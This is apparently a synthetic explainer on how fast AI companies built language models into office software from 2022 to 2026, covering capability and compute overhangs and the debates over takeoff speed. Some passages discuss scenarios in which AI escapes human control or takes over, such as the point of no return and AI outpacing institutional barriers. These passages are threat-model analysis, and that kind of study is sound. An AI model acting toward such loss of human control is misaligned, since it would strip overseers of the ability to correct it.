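# Rapid deployment of language models in office software, capability overhang and the speed of AI takeoff

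## What is the worry about putting language models into office software quickly?

Since late 2022, AI companies have built language models into chat services, search engines and the office software people use for documents, email and spreadsheets, often within months of training the models. Some researchers and commentators worry that this speed gives schools, employers and governments too little time to adjust to each new ability, and that the customers and money companies gain help them build more powerful AI sooner. Others argue that early release lets people get used to the technology in small steps, so that no single step comes as a great shock.

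The worry is mostly about later systems, because people can fairly easily adjust to a tool that drafts email. The companies making these tools also aim to build systems that can do nearly all cognitive work. The habits, contracts and rivalries that form around today's office tools may affect how quickly those systems arrive and how ready people are for them.

### Basic terms

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of writing. From this it learns grammar and facts and becomes fairly good at tasks such as summarising. At this stage it does not follow instructions reliably, so developers train it further. OpenAI (2022) described how it did this for ChatGPT in its launch post. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant,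 and the model learned from these examples. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI trained a second model on the rankings and used its scores to push the chat model towards better replies. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that it could fail on a question but answer it correctly when it was slightly reworded.

A chat feature is a text box where a user types requests to a language model in ordinary language. In office software, the feature usually also gives the model some of the user's own material. Microsoft (2023) announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Word, Excel, Outlook and its other office programs. A worker can ask it for a message telling the team about a change in product strategy. Copilot then drafts an update from the morning's meetings, emails and chats, and the worker can keep, edit or discard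 the draft.

An AI agent uses a model to choose a series of actions (searching files, filling in a form, sending a message), carries them out through other software, and picks each next action based on the result. The office products of early 2023 were mostly chat features. By April 2026 Google was promoting agents in its office suite, and SiliconANGLE's *With Workspace Intelligence, Google's productivity suite gets more AI smarts* (2026) reported that the company no longer wanted an assistant that waits for a prompt. This change makes mistakes more serious, because a person can catch an error in a draft before using it, but an agent may send the error to a client before anyone checks.

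*Timelines* are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches some stated level, such as doing nearly all cognitive work. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having large but partial effects to far exceeding human ability. Suppose AI far exceeds human ability in 2040. People would have had twelve years to learn from increasingly strong AI if its effects became large in 2028, but only one year if they became large in 2039. The timeline is the same in both cases, but takeoff is much faster in the second. Writers define the start and end of takeoff differently, so a claim that it will be "fast" means little unless its author specifies both.

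### From ChatGPT to Copilot, November 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free of charge and with little ceremony. The model behind it had finished training early that year, so much of the underlying ability had existed for months before the public could try it. Even OpenAI's own employees underestimated the demand. According to an account that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) excerpted on his blog, some of them ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the service reached a million users within five days.

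Ten weeks later, on 7 February 2023, Microsoft added a chat feature to its search engine, Bing, and its browser, Edge. Microsoft said the OpenAI model behind it was more powerful than ChatGPT, opened a limited preview with a waiting list, and planned to admit millions of people in the following weeks (Microsoft, 2023). Bing had few users, and Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google by being first with conversational answers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the launch audience that the "race starts today" in search and that the company would move fast (Goldman, 2023, *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*).

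Google responded on 14 March by announcing features for Workspace, its suite of email, document and spreadsheet programs, that would draft documents, make charts, summarise email threads and take notes in video meetings. Kahn (2023), in *GPT-4 debuts and Google beats Microsoft in race to add generative A.I.*, noted that Google was in such a hurry to get ahead of Microsoft that it had not decided what to charge for its new AI products. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, after what it described as six months of alignment work (quoted in Willison, 2023).

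Microsoft announced 365 Copilot, which used GPT-4 among other models, two days later, on 16 March. O'Donnell reported in *Microsoft Copilot enables next-gen AI for Word, Excel and other Office applications* that Microsoft also confirmed Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Some members of the public had therefore been using the model for weeks before OpenAI announced it. O'Donnell, an industry analyst for nearly 25 years, wrote that he had never seen advances move faster or competition get more intense.

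People inside the companies also seem to have felt the pressure. Kahn cited reporting by The Verge and Platformer that Microsoft had recently disbanded its AI ethics and society team, which had been urging a slower rollout. In a leaked recording, a manager told the team that Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wanted OpenAI's technology throughout the company as quickly as possible. Just over a week after GPT-4's release, OpenAI announced plug-ins that connected the model to other services, including one that could access a user's email. In *AI #5*, the blogger Zvi ironically called this "a clear, safe, deliberate pace".

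Very little of this reached offices that spring. Copilot was open to 20 business customers at first, according to *Microsoft is adding an A.I. Copilot to its office software* (Hadero, 2023), and Google was letting in selected testers in stages over the year. O'Donnell judged that both companies' announcements still held more vision than reality. Google made its office add-on, by then called Duet AI, generally available on 29 August, five and a half months after the March announcement (Google, 2023). The episode is good evidence that companies were racing to announce products, but much weaker evidence that office work was changing at the same speed.

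### Jan Leike's warning

The best-known objection from inside the industry came from Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making AI systems do what people intend. He questioned the scramble to build language models deeply into the economy, asking, "can we pause and think whether it is wise to do so?" He said the technology was immature and nobody understood how it worked, and warned that carelessness would lead to "a lot of correlated failures". Willison (2023) posted the full text on 13 April 2023, four weeks after the Copilot announcement.

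Correlated failures are failures that happen together because they share a cause. Clerks tend to make different mistakes from one another, and colleagues catch many of them. But if a thousand firms give the same task to the same model, one flaw in the model can produce the same mistake in all of them at once, and comparing one firm's work with another's won't reveal it because the results will match. The danger grows as more organisations depend on a model and as it becomes harder for them to go back to working without it. This is presumably why Leike was concerned about *deep* integration rather than people trying out a chatbot.

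Leike's warning concerned the use of models, unlike a better-known request from the same spring. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). The two remedies could have opposite effects on the gap between what models can do and what people do with them, which some people consider a danger in itself. The gap would shrink if training paused while offices kept adopting existing models, but it would grow if offices held back while training continued.

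Leike also made no claim about takeoff or about powerful AI coming sooner. His point holds even if AI never gets much better than GPT-4. He later moved to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and signed a letter from AI company employees about being able to pace the development of the most advanced systems. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic endorsed the letter, saying such pacing was needed "so society can prepare". That reason is closer to the wider worry, which needs a longer argument than Leike's.

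### The argument step by step

Put in order, the wider argument goes like this:

1. Companies put new models into products soon after training them, because each fears losing customers to a rival that moves first.
2. Offices take up the new features quickly, because they already use the software that contains them.
3. Use feeds back into AI development, through revenue, user feedback and the pressure on rivals to respond.
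4. Schools, courts, legislatures and employers adjust at their own slower pace.
5. So society has less time to prepare, both for each new ability and for the far more capable systems that may follow.

The events of early 2023 support the claim about companies well enough, at least for that period. The claim about offices depends on the *installed base*, meaning the users and organisations already connected to a product, who receive a new model when the supplier switches to it. In March 2023, Google said that more than 3 billion people already benefited from older AI features in Workspace, such as suggested phrases in email. A supplier with that many users does not have to find customers for a new model one by one. In May 2026, *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O* (Kurian, 2026) presented both a new family of models and its delivery to Workspace customers.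 But workers may ignore a new button in a familiar program, or use it once a month to shorten an email, and neither puts much strain on any institution.

Microsoft's launch posts give some support to the idea that use feeds back into development. For both Bing and Copilot, the company wrote that it wanted user feedback to improve its models. But the Copilot post also promised that Microsoft would not train the underlying language models on customers' data or prompts. If the company keeps that promise, customers' private documents won't be used to train the next model, and feedback will have to come from more limited sources such as ratings, complaints and sales. Some feedback also makes models safer. OpenAI wrote in its ChatGPT post that lessons from earlier releases had helped reduce harmful and untruthful outputs.

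School essays are an example of how slowly institutions adapt. Kahn observed that Google's announcement did not address whether the company would try to stop students from using the new writing features to cheat, which left the problem to schools. The software company only has to switch the feature on, but a school that wants to respond has to agree on rules, redesign assignments and train its teachers, and it can hardly do this in the middle of a term.

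Even if all of this is right, early release does not necessarily leave institutions less time to adapt. An institution's adaptation period runs from the date a capability becomes visible to the date by which the institution must have adjusted to it. Releasing a model six months earlier makes the capability visible six months earlier, which on its own gives the institution more time. The period shrinks only if early release also brings the deadline forward by more than six months. That could happen if release causes a rapid rise in use that would otherwise have built up slowly, or if it provokes rivals into releasing models they would have held back. Much of the disagreement is over whether this does happen, which is an empirical question.

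### Compression, acceleration and smoothing

People on both sides often run together three claims that need different evidence.

*Compression* is the claim that society gets less time to adapt to each capability. It can be true even if the most powerful systems arrive when they otherwise would have. An employer that needs two years to write a policy, retrain staff and renegotiate contracts will fall behind if a substantially different tool arrives every six months. The employer can respond by skipping three versions and adopting the fourth, but this is harder for a school or a fraud investigator, who has to cope with whatever other people are already using.

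*Acceleration* is a claim about timelines, that rapid deployment makes more powerful AI arrive sooner. It depends almost entirely on how the use of current models affects the development of new ones. If office sales pay for computing power and research that companies could not otherwise have afforded, early release brings the date forward. If investors would have supplied the money anyway, or if product work takes engineers and chips away from research, early release could have little effect or even delay more powerful AI. How fast offices adopt the tools matters here only to the extent that it changes what AI developers can do.

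*Smoothing* is the contrary claim, that early release makes the change more gradual. Suppose a company finishes a better model every year for three years. If it releases each one when it is ready, the public gets three moderate improvements and has time to find the faults in each. If it releases only the third, the public gets the whole improvement at once, with no practice. OpenAI calls releasing in stages "iterative deployment", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended early release on similar grounds. The claim is more about how gradual takeoff will be than when it will happen, and it assumes that the company would have kept training better models in private if it had not released them.

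Smoothing and acceleration can both happen. Early release might turn one large jump in year ten into five smaller steps, with the last arriving in year six. People would get more warning but less time overall, and whether they were better off would depend on how they used the warning. Smoothing and compression conflict more directly, but which one matters more may depend on the institution. A software firm that starts experimenting with the first weak model gets years of useful practice, while a legislature that acts only once the harm is plain may gain nothing from those years and end up having to regulate tools that every office already uses.

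## What is a capability overhang, and how large is it?

Early release can only use up a stock of untapped ability if such a stock exists. Writers on AI call it an "overhang", meaning something that has piled up and could take effect all at once. They disagree about whether what has piled up is computer chips, money for training, abilities that nobody has found yet, or well-known abilities that few people use.

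### Idle computers

The older idea of an overhang is about hardware. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) considered what would happen if computers kept getting cheaper while the software for human-like intelligence proved extremely hard to write. When somebody wrote it, there would be an enormous amount of cheap computing power to run it on. Copies of the program could soon outnumber humans, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. Muehlhauser and Bostrom called this a "computing overhang" and thought it could make the change from human to machine control quite sudden.

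The size of the effect depends on how much hardware one copy needs. If ten million suitable chips exist when someone finishes the program, and each copy needs ten, a million copies could be at work as soon as the chips' owners switched them over. If a copy needs all ten million, there will be only one until factories make more chips. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a short reference entry on AI forecasting, gives much the same description of the case without an overhang, in which the first powerful AI is very expensive to run, so it stays rare for a while.

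Bostrom fitted spare hardware into a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves in response. Spare hardware keeps recalcitrance low, because a project can grow many times over just by buying more machines.

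A good objection in the discussion below the guide is that hardware can partly make up for poor software, so anyone close to human-level AI would probably have bought plenty of it already. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly argues that Bostrom's idea requires AI researchers to "leave money on the table". The history of language models mostly supports this objection, since developers made progress by using more and more chips rather than leaving them idle while they looked for better software. But the objection applies less well to *running* AI than to training it. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer that has just finished training has enough chips to run a great many copies at once.

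### Training runs that nobody has paid for

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. By a rough estimate, the computing power to train it cost $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development at the time, so any of them could have afforded a training run 100 times as large. The unused resource in this case was money. Chips were scarcer. GPT-3 needed about 1% of what Nvidia, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter, so a run 100 times as large would have taken roughly a full quarter's sales.

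Some people who did this arithmetic expected much larger projects within months. Nine months later, no company had announced a training run that used close to 100 times GPT-3's computing power. Enough money was available, but persuading the people who controlled it was harder than the forecasters had expected. We can use this kind of overhang to estimate how quickly something could happen once people decide to do it, but they may take years to decide.

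Both of these ideas are called "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang", which causes a lot of confusion. Many people in the field use the phrase to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. That isn't very informative, because the amount of hardware needed depends on the method, and a good enough method would need very little. A more useful definition is that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. People usually mean this when they argue that a pause in training would build up an overhang, but it leaves out Bostrom's case, in which the software already exists and spreads across idle machines. In the broad sense, a compute overhang is existing computing power that could quickly go into training *or* running much stronger AI. It is safest to avoid the phrase or define it every time.

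### Abilities that nobody has tried

Jack Clark (2022), in *Import AI 310*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, used "overhang" differently, to mean abilities that models already have but people haven't discovered. He was discussing a list of 137 "emergent" abilities compiled by the researcher Jason Wei. Small models do very badly at these tasks and larger models suddenly do much better. Examples include arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in college medicine. Researchers knew about these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each one. Clark asked about all the abilities "we haven't thought to test for", and concluded that models at the time were far more capable than people realised.

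Clark (2023) returned to the subject in *Import AI 321*, the week GPT-4 came out. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the companies already building products on GPT-4 knew the full extent of what it could do. He called the first applications "the comparatively dumb ones" and expected users to discover the better ones together over the following months and years. If he was right, Microsoft could only partly describe the uses of Copilot, the tool for office workers it announced that same week. He also pointed out that nobody knew the full range of possible misuses.

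The size of this kind of overhang is very hard to estimate. When a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or the user may have asked in the wrong way. When nobody has tried the task, there is no result to study. Releasing a model helps, because millions of users will try things that the company's testers would never think of. This gives the smoothing argument some support, although those users will also find the harmful abilities.

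### Abilities that people know about and don't use

A law firm might have a language model in its word processor that is good at checking contracts against their Welsh translations, though nobody there has thought of asking it to. Everyone at the firm knows the model can summarise contracts, but the clerks still write summaries by hand because the partners haven't approved the tool for clients' documents. An afternoon of experiments might uncover the translation check, but the clerks can't use the model for summaries until someone writes a policy, talks to the insurer and trains them.

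*Capability overhang* is the gap between what existing AI models can do and what people actually use them for. It includes both known abilities that people don't use and abilities that nobody has discovered, since nobody uses those on purpose.

The difference between a capability overhang and a compute overhang matters a great deal for takeoff. A compute overhang could quickly make AI itself much stronger or much more plentiful, while a capability overhang could quickly increase AI's effects on work even if no company ever trained a better model.

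### OpenAI's measurement

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defined the overhang as the difference between what AI tools can do and how typical users are using them, and estimated it by counting reasoning tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and reasoning tokens are the ones a model produces while it works through a problem before answering. Harder questions usually make the model produce more of them, so OpenAI used the count as a proxy for *depth of use*, meaning how demanding people's tasks are. It counted tokens only for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan, because they all have the same automatic access to reasoning models.

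A "power user" at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. If both figures describe roughly the same people, power users also sent more than twice as many messages, so a good part of the sevenfold gap comes from using ChatGPT more often rather than asking it harder questions.

OpenAI's average employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median Plus subscriber. Employees also used more than five times as many per message. OpenAI considered this a low estimate because it excluded Codex, the coding tool its engineers mostly use. But a few extremely heavy users can raise an average a lot without changing the median, so the 15 and the 7 are not directly comparable.

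OpenAI also compared the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users. Subscribers in the leading countries each used three times as many reasoning tokens as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam ranked highest, ahead of many much richer countries. In its note on methods, OpenAI acknowledged that the $20 subscription price is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there may be unusually intensive users. The ranking probably reflects who buys a subscription in each country as well as how people there use AI.

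The gap between leading and typical countries varied by activity. People in Singapore, the heaviest users of ChatGPT for coding, each sent over three times as many coding messages as people in a typical country. For finding information and making creative media, the leading countries were only 46% ahead. Use of more advanced tools, such as data analysis and agents, was two to four times as high in leading countries as in a typical one, while use of search and voice differed much less.

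OpenAI also gave figures for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to large organisations. Among people who used it at least once a month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. The other 81% had used data analysis at least once, but may not have made it part of their work.

To show what AI can do, the company pointed to GDPval, its test of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2, its leading model at the time, completed about 70% of them as well as industry experts. There was no matching figure for the share of such tasks that people give to AI, so the gap between ability and use can't be calculated.

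### What the sevenfold gap can tell us

The main problem is that OpenAI compared users with one another, which doesn't measure the gap between what people do with the models and what the models can do. The ratio would still be seven if every subscriber used ten times as many reasoning tokens, even though people would presumably be getting much more out of the models. It would also stay at seven if the models became twice as capable and nobody changed their habits, although the overhang would have grown. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that its proxy doesn't accurately measure the most the tools can do. It argued that the real gap is probably larger, because a count based on Plus subscribers leaves out the most advanced users, such as those on the more expensive Pro plan, and abilities available only to software developers.

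Including those users would probably make the ratio larger. But a large ratio indicates untapped ability only if the median subscriber has as much use for difficult reasoning as the power user does. A florist may pay the same $20 a month as a programmer but get everything she needs from ten short questions a week. Her low token count would then not indicate untapped ability.

More reasoning doesn't always mean more value, either. A model may need much less reasoning to write a spreadsheet formula that saves someone an afternoon than to solve a chess puzzle that saves no one any time. One of the users OpenAI presented as a success is Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor whose two clinics serve about 4,300 patients. She has ChatGPT draft replies to patients from national guidelines, then checks and personalises them, which reportedly saves her about a third of her time. This kind of drafting doesn't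 obviously require much reasoning, so a doctor like her could get a lot of value from ChatGPT and still look like a typical user in the token counts. The measure could also fall because a newer model had improved and needed fewer steps to solve the same problem.

OpenAI's evidence that deeper use is beneficial came from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 organisations. Those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. This could be because the features save time, or because people whose jobs suit AI have more reason to use them. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that the token figures don't show that a country or company is more productive, let alone that AI is the cause. It added that OpenAI can't see how much people use other companies' models, and that the 19% who had never tried data analysis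 may have no data to analyse.

The objection about data analysis seems right, and it applies to the other figures too. A better study would take people who do the same job at the same firm, train a random half of them in the advanced tools, and see whether their work improved more than that of the rest. If it did, that would be good evidence of ability going to waste.

### What OpenAI gains from the idea

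OpenAI's definition also shifted between statements. Three days before the report, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) described the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the *value* that people, businesses and countries get from it. On the day of the report, Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) described it as the gap between those who are taking advantage of the tools and everybody else. (George Osborne, a former British chancellor, runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments.) These two gaps and the one in the report are different quantities. A country could close the gap between its people without getting any closer to using all that the models can do, and it could use AI for everything it can do without getting much value from it.

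The description of the sevenfold figure also became grander. OpenAI said that seven times the "thinking power" meant seven times the computing power. *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026) reports that a week or so later Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote that frontier users consumed seven times "the amount of intelligence" of the average user. The underlying data was still a count of tokens, and the comparison was with the median user.

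OpenAI benefits if people believe they should use more AI. Its report on the overhang proposed, as a remedy, an expanded OpenAI for Countries with programmes for schools, health services, skills training and cybersecurity. heise online argued that the company could become too big to fail if enough governments and businesses relied on it, because switching to another supplier would be slow and expensive.

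OpenAI also has a lot of computing capacity to fill. Estrada reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts. That is close to $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. But heavier use doesn't automatically earn the company more, because ChatGPT Plus subscribers pay a flat fee. A subscriber who uses seven times as many tokens costs OpenAI more and pays nothing extra. OpenAI gains if heavy users move to more expensive plans, employers sign contracts, or customers come to depend on the product.

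None of this makes the figures false, but the word "overhang" tends to suggest that people use AI so little because they have fallen behind the technology. Some of them may instead have tried a feature and found that it wasn't worth the trouble. Estrada quoted Friar's own account of a meeting of finance chiefs at Davos, who were convinced that AI was coming but said that deployment depended on the return on investment, clean data and simpler systems. A model that can analyse a tidy spreadsheet in a test may be no help to a firm whose records sit in six incompatible databases. The size of the overhang depends heavily on whether the model counts as able to do that firm's analysis, which is partly a matter of definition.

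Language models very probably have some untapped ability, and perhaps a great deal. But no one has yet produced a credible estimate of how much, and the sevenfold ratio isn't one.

### How slow adoption can store up a jump

Even without a good measurement, simple arithmetic shows why the gap matters for the speed of change. The numbers here are invented. AI can do 20% of office tasks in year 1, 40% in year 2, 60% in year 3 and 80% in year 4. Offices start by using it for nothing, and each year they close a fraction *k* of the gap between what AI can do and what they already use it for:

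Use this year = use last year + *k* × (what AI can do this year − use last year)

In one version, offices are slow at first, with *k* = 0.1 for three years, and then something raises *k* to 0.5. In the other, *k* is 0.5 from the start.

| Year | Tasks AI can do | Use, slow then fast | Use, fast throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 5.8% | 25% |
| 3 | 60% | 11.2% | 42.5% |
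| 4 | 80% | 45.6% | 61.3% |

In year 4, the offices that were slow at first go from 11% to nearly 46%, a jump of 34 points, while the offices that were fast throughout rise by 19 points. AI improves by the same amount in both versions, and both sets of offices take up half of the AI ability they weren't yet using. The slow starters jump further only because they have more unused ability to take up. Their staff, customers and regulators have to deal with most of the change in one year, although these offices still use AI less than the others at the end of it.

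So releasing each model promptly isn't enough to make the change gradual. Both sets of offices had access to the same models on the same dates, and using the models made the change more gradual.

A large gap produces a jump in use only if something also makes offices adopt faster. If *k* stayed at 0.1 in year 4, use would reach only 18%, a rise of 7 points, and the overhang would keep growing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that better models would be easier to put to use. Getting much value out of the models of that time took a lot of tedious integration work, such as connecting them to a company's files and rebuilding procedures around them. He expected later systems to work more like a remote employee, whom a firm can take on without redesigning everything first. If such a system arrives before firms have finished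 integrating the weaker models, they can skip much of that work, and the economic effect of AI could rise abruptly. In the example, this raises *k* from 0.1 to 0.5.

The argument is reasonable for technical obstacles, since an agent that can navigate six databases on its own removes a real reason for delay. But someone still has to decide who is liable for its mistakes and whether it may read clients' files. Where those are the main obstacles, *k* may hardly change when the better model arrives.

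Firms are also unlikely to all speed up at once. If half of the slow offices moved to *k* = 0.5 in year 4 and the other half stayed at 0.1, overall use would rise by about 21 points instead of 34, only slightly more than in offices that had adopted quickly from the start. Use in the half that sped up would still rise by the full 34 points.

However, firms that believe Aschenbrenner have a good reason to wait. Spending two years connecting a model to the company's systems makes little sense if its successor will be able to do the job without help. Each firm that waits avoids some wasted effort, but it also keeps current use low, which leaves a larger overhang when the successor arrives.

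## What is a soft takeoff, and how does everyday use of AI affect it?

A *soft takeoff* is gradual and lasts years. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from *impact takeoff*, how quickly its effects on the world grow. A takeoff can be soft in one sense and hard in the other. For example, a sudden rise in office use would shock employers, but AI itself might be improving quite steadily at the time. The best-known definitions of takeoff mostly cover only one of the two senses.

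### When to start the clock

Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically everything. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* describes his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Today's office assistants predate human-level AI, so they affect takeoff in his sense only through their influence on later systems.

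Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that uses the world economy instead. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy usually grows by about 3%. The takeoff would be slow if growth ran at 10%, 15%, 22% and 32% in successive years before hitting 100%, and fast if it stayed at 3% for those four years and then hit 100%.

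AI Impacts looked for past cases that count as fast by this test and found only two apparent ones. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The other case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, coincides with the start of farming, but the records are sparse. The industrial revolution counts as slow. A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual by historical standards, though two or three economic revolutions are weak evidence about the next one.

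AI output can also grow smoothly and still fail the test for a soft takeoff. If AI's output simply adds to people's and grows tenfold a year, it might go from 1% of human output to 10%, then 100%, then 1,000%. Total output would rise by 9%, then 82%, then 450%, so the economy would double within a year before it had doubled over a four-year period. Christiano has put the dividing line at roughly a tripling of AI output each year. He also thinks people and AI will probably produce more together than separately, which would spread the growth over a longer period.

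Tom Davidson (2023), in a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, measures takeoff from a much earlier point than Bostrom does. He measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. He concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes, such as self-driving, might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He estimates that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if everyone who could profit from it used it.

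AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the "engineering and workflow adjustments necessary for AI to perform the task" in real work, and "could make these adjustments within 1 year" if they made it a priority. AI can therefore meet this definition at the firm with six incompatible databases if the firm could profitably sort them out in eight months, even if it never does. To count as automating a task, rather than just being able to perform it, AI must also be plentiful enough to replace everyone who does the task.

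Davidson's measure is therefore one of capability. AI could pass his 20% mark while offices used it for 3% of their work, which would leave a very large capability overhang. Under these definitions, two people can also agree completely about the future and still disagree about what to call the takeoff. If AI went from 20% to 100% in three years and reached superintelligence within another year, as Davidson thought likely, Bostrom's measure would cover only the time after AI reached 100%, and the takeoff would be moderate. Christiano's test could come out either way, depending on how much of AI's ability the economy had put to use.

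### Does a slower takeoff mean larger effects sooner?

Christiano claimed that a slow takeoff would give AI "a larger impact on the world, sooner". If takeoff ends in 2040 either way, for instance, large effects might begin in 2028 with a slow takeoff rather than in 2039 with a fast one. On this view, people who expect a slow takeoff expect offices, laboratories and armies to change earlier than people who expect a fast one do.

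Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that a hard takeoff is likely, called this phrasing "disingenuous" in a line-by-line commentary that begins his 2021 exchange with Christiano. He objected that the two sides don't agree on a fixed date for the arrival of superintelligence. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may expect it in 2033, while someone who expects a slow one may expect the first large effects in 2037 and superintelligence in 2045. In that case, the person who expects a slow takeoff expects large effects *later*.

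Christiano and Yudkowsky are both right about the arithmetic. Christiano's claim holds if the end date stays the same, but Yudkowsky objects that people who disagree about takeoff usually disagree about the end date too. For office software, we need to know whether spreading today's tools would itself change that date, and neither argument settles this.

Everyday use of AI might well change the timing of a soft takeoff. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), Raemon tentatively argued that a smooth takeoff should on average reach its end sooner, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff developers would make serious use of AI for this only near the end. He wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", because policymakers would otherwise take "slow takeoff" to mean that they had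 more time.

The disagreement about wording reflects a deeper one about how much effect weaker systems would have. Christiano expected that somebody would build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one would have nearly as large an effect. Yudkowsky more or less accepted the first claim but rejected the second. He argued that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical but of little use to anyone. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery behind human intelligence but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

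Christiano answered that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies will try hard to make each AI system useful. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small genetic change had still produced a mind that could master farming, chemistry and nuclear physics, so some small changes must open up many fields at once. I think the chimpanzee example is decent evidence that such a jump is possible, but rather poor evidence that commercial developers will stumble on one before their weaker products become valuable.

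Institutions also slow AI's effect on the economy. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would change very little, because most of the delay came afterwards. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI was strong enough to get around such barriers, and by then it would be too late to react. Office software is a partial exception, since a new model can reach existing users without a clinical trial or a building permit.

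Events since 2021 fit Christiano's picture somewhat better. Weaker systems have proved useful, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. But world output is still growing far more slowly than 19% a year, and Yudkowsky never denied that there would be impressive forerunners.

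### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Growth and the point of no return may result from different AI abilities, after different delays. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be far too expensive to transform the economy but still worth the price to a political faction. A government might also keep its best systems for itself, so they would never show up in sales.

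His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Anyone who had waited for the growth figures would have noticed this shift in power more than a century late.

The measure can mislead in the other direction too. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. People could then have very strong AI tools for years without getting much richer. The eventual takeoff might count as fast by Christiano's test, even though everyone had plenty of time to see it coming.

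Kokotajlo would rather ask whether small failures come before catastrophic ones, whether the important AI systems differ from one another, how alert people are to the risk, how many projects have advanced AI, and how strange the world has already become. Everyday use of AI probably makes early small failures more likely and people more alert, because they see the tool make mistakes and learn from them. But it may reduce the variety of important AI systems. If most offices use the same two or three models, they'll be exposed to the correlated failures that Leike warned about.

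GDP is a reasonable measure of AI's economic impact because it is public and depends on what people do with AI rather than on what a company demonstrates. But it reflects that impact late, so it is a poor source of early warning.

### How Davidson's model works

Davidson estimates how long takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more *effective compute* developers need to train AI that could do 100% of cognitive tasks than to train AI that could do 20%. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the quality of the software, so it doubles if better training methods get twice as much out of each calculation, even on the same chips. Davidson's best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was plausible.

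The speed depends on three things that multiply together:

Effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute rises fivefold in a year if software becomes twice as good, chips give 25% more calculations per dollar, and spending doubles. Davidson's simplest calculation starts at about that pace. Effective compute can grow this fast at first partly because developers can use a larger share of the world's AI chips for their biggest training runs. Once that share can't rise much further, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year.

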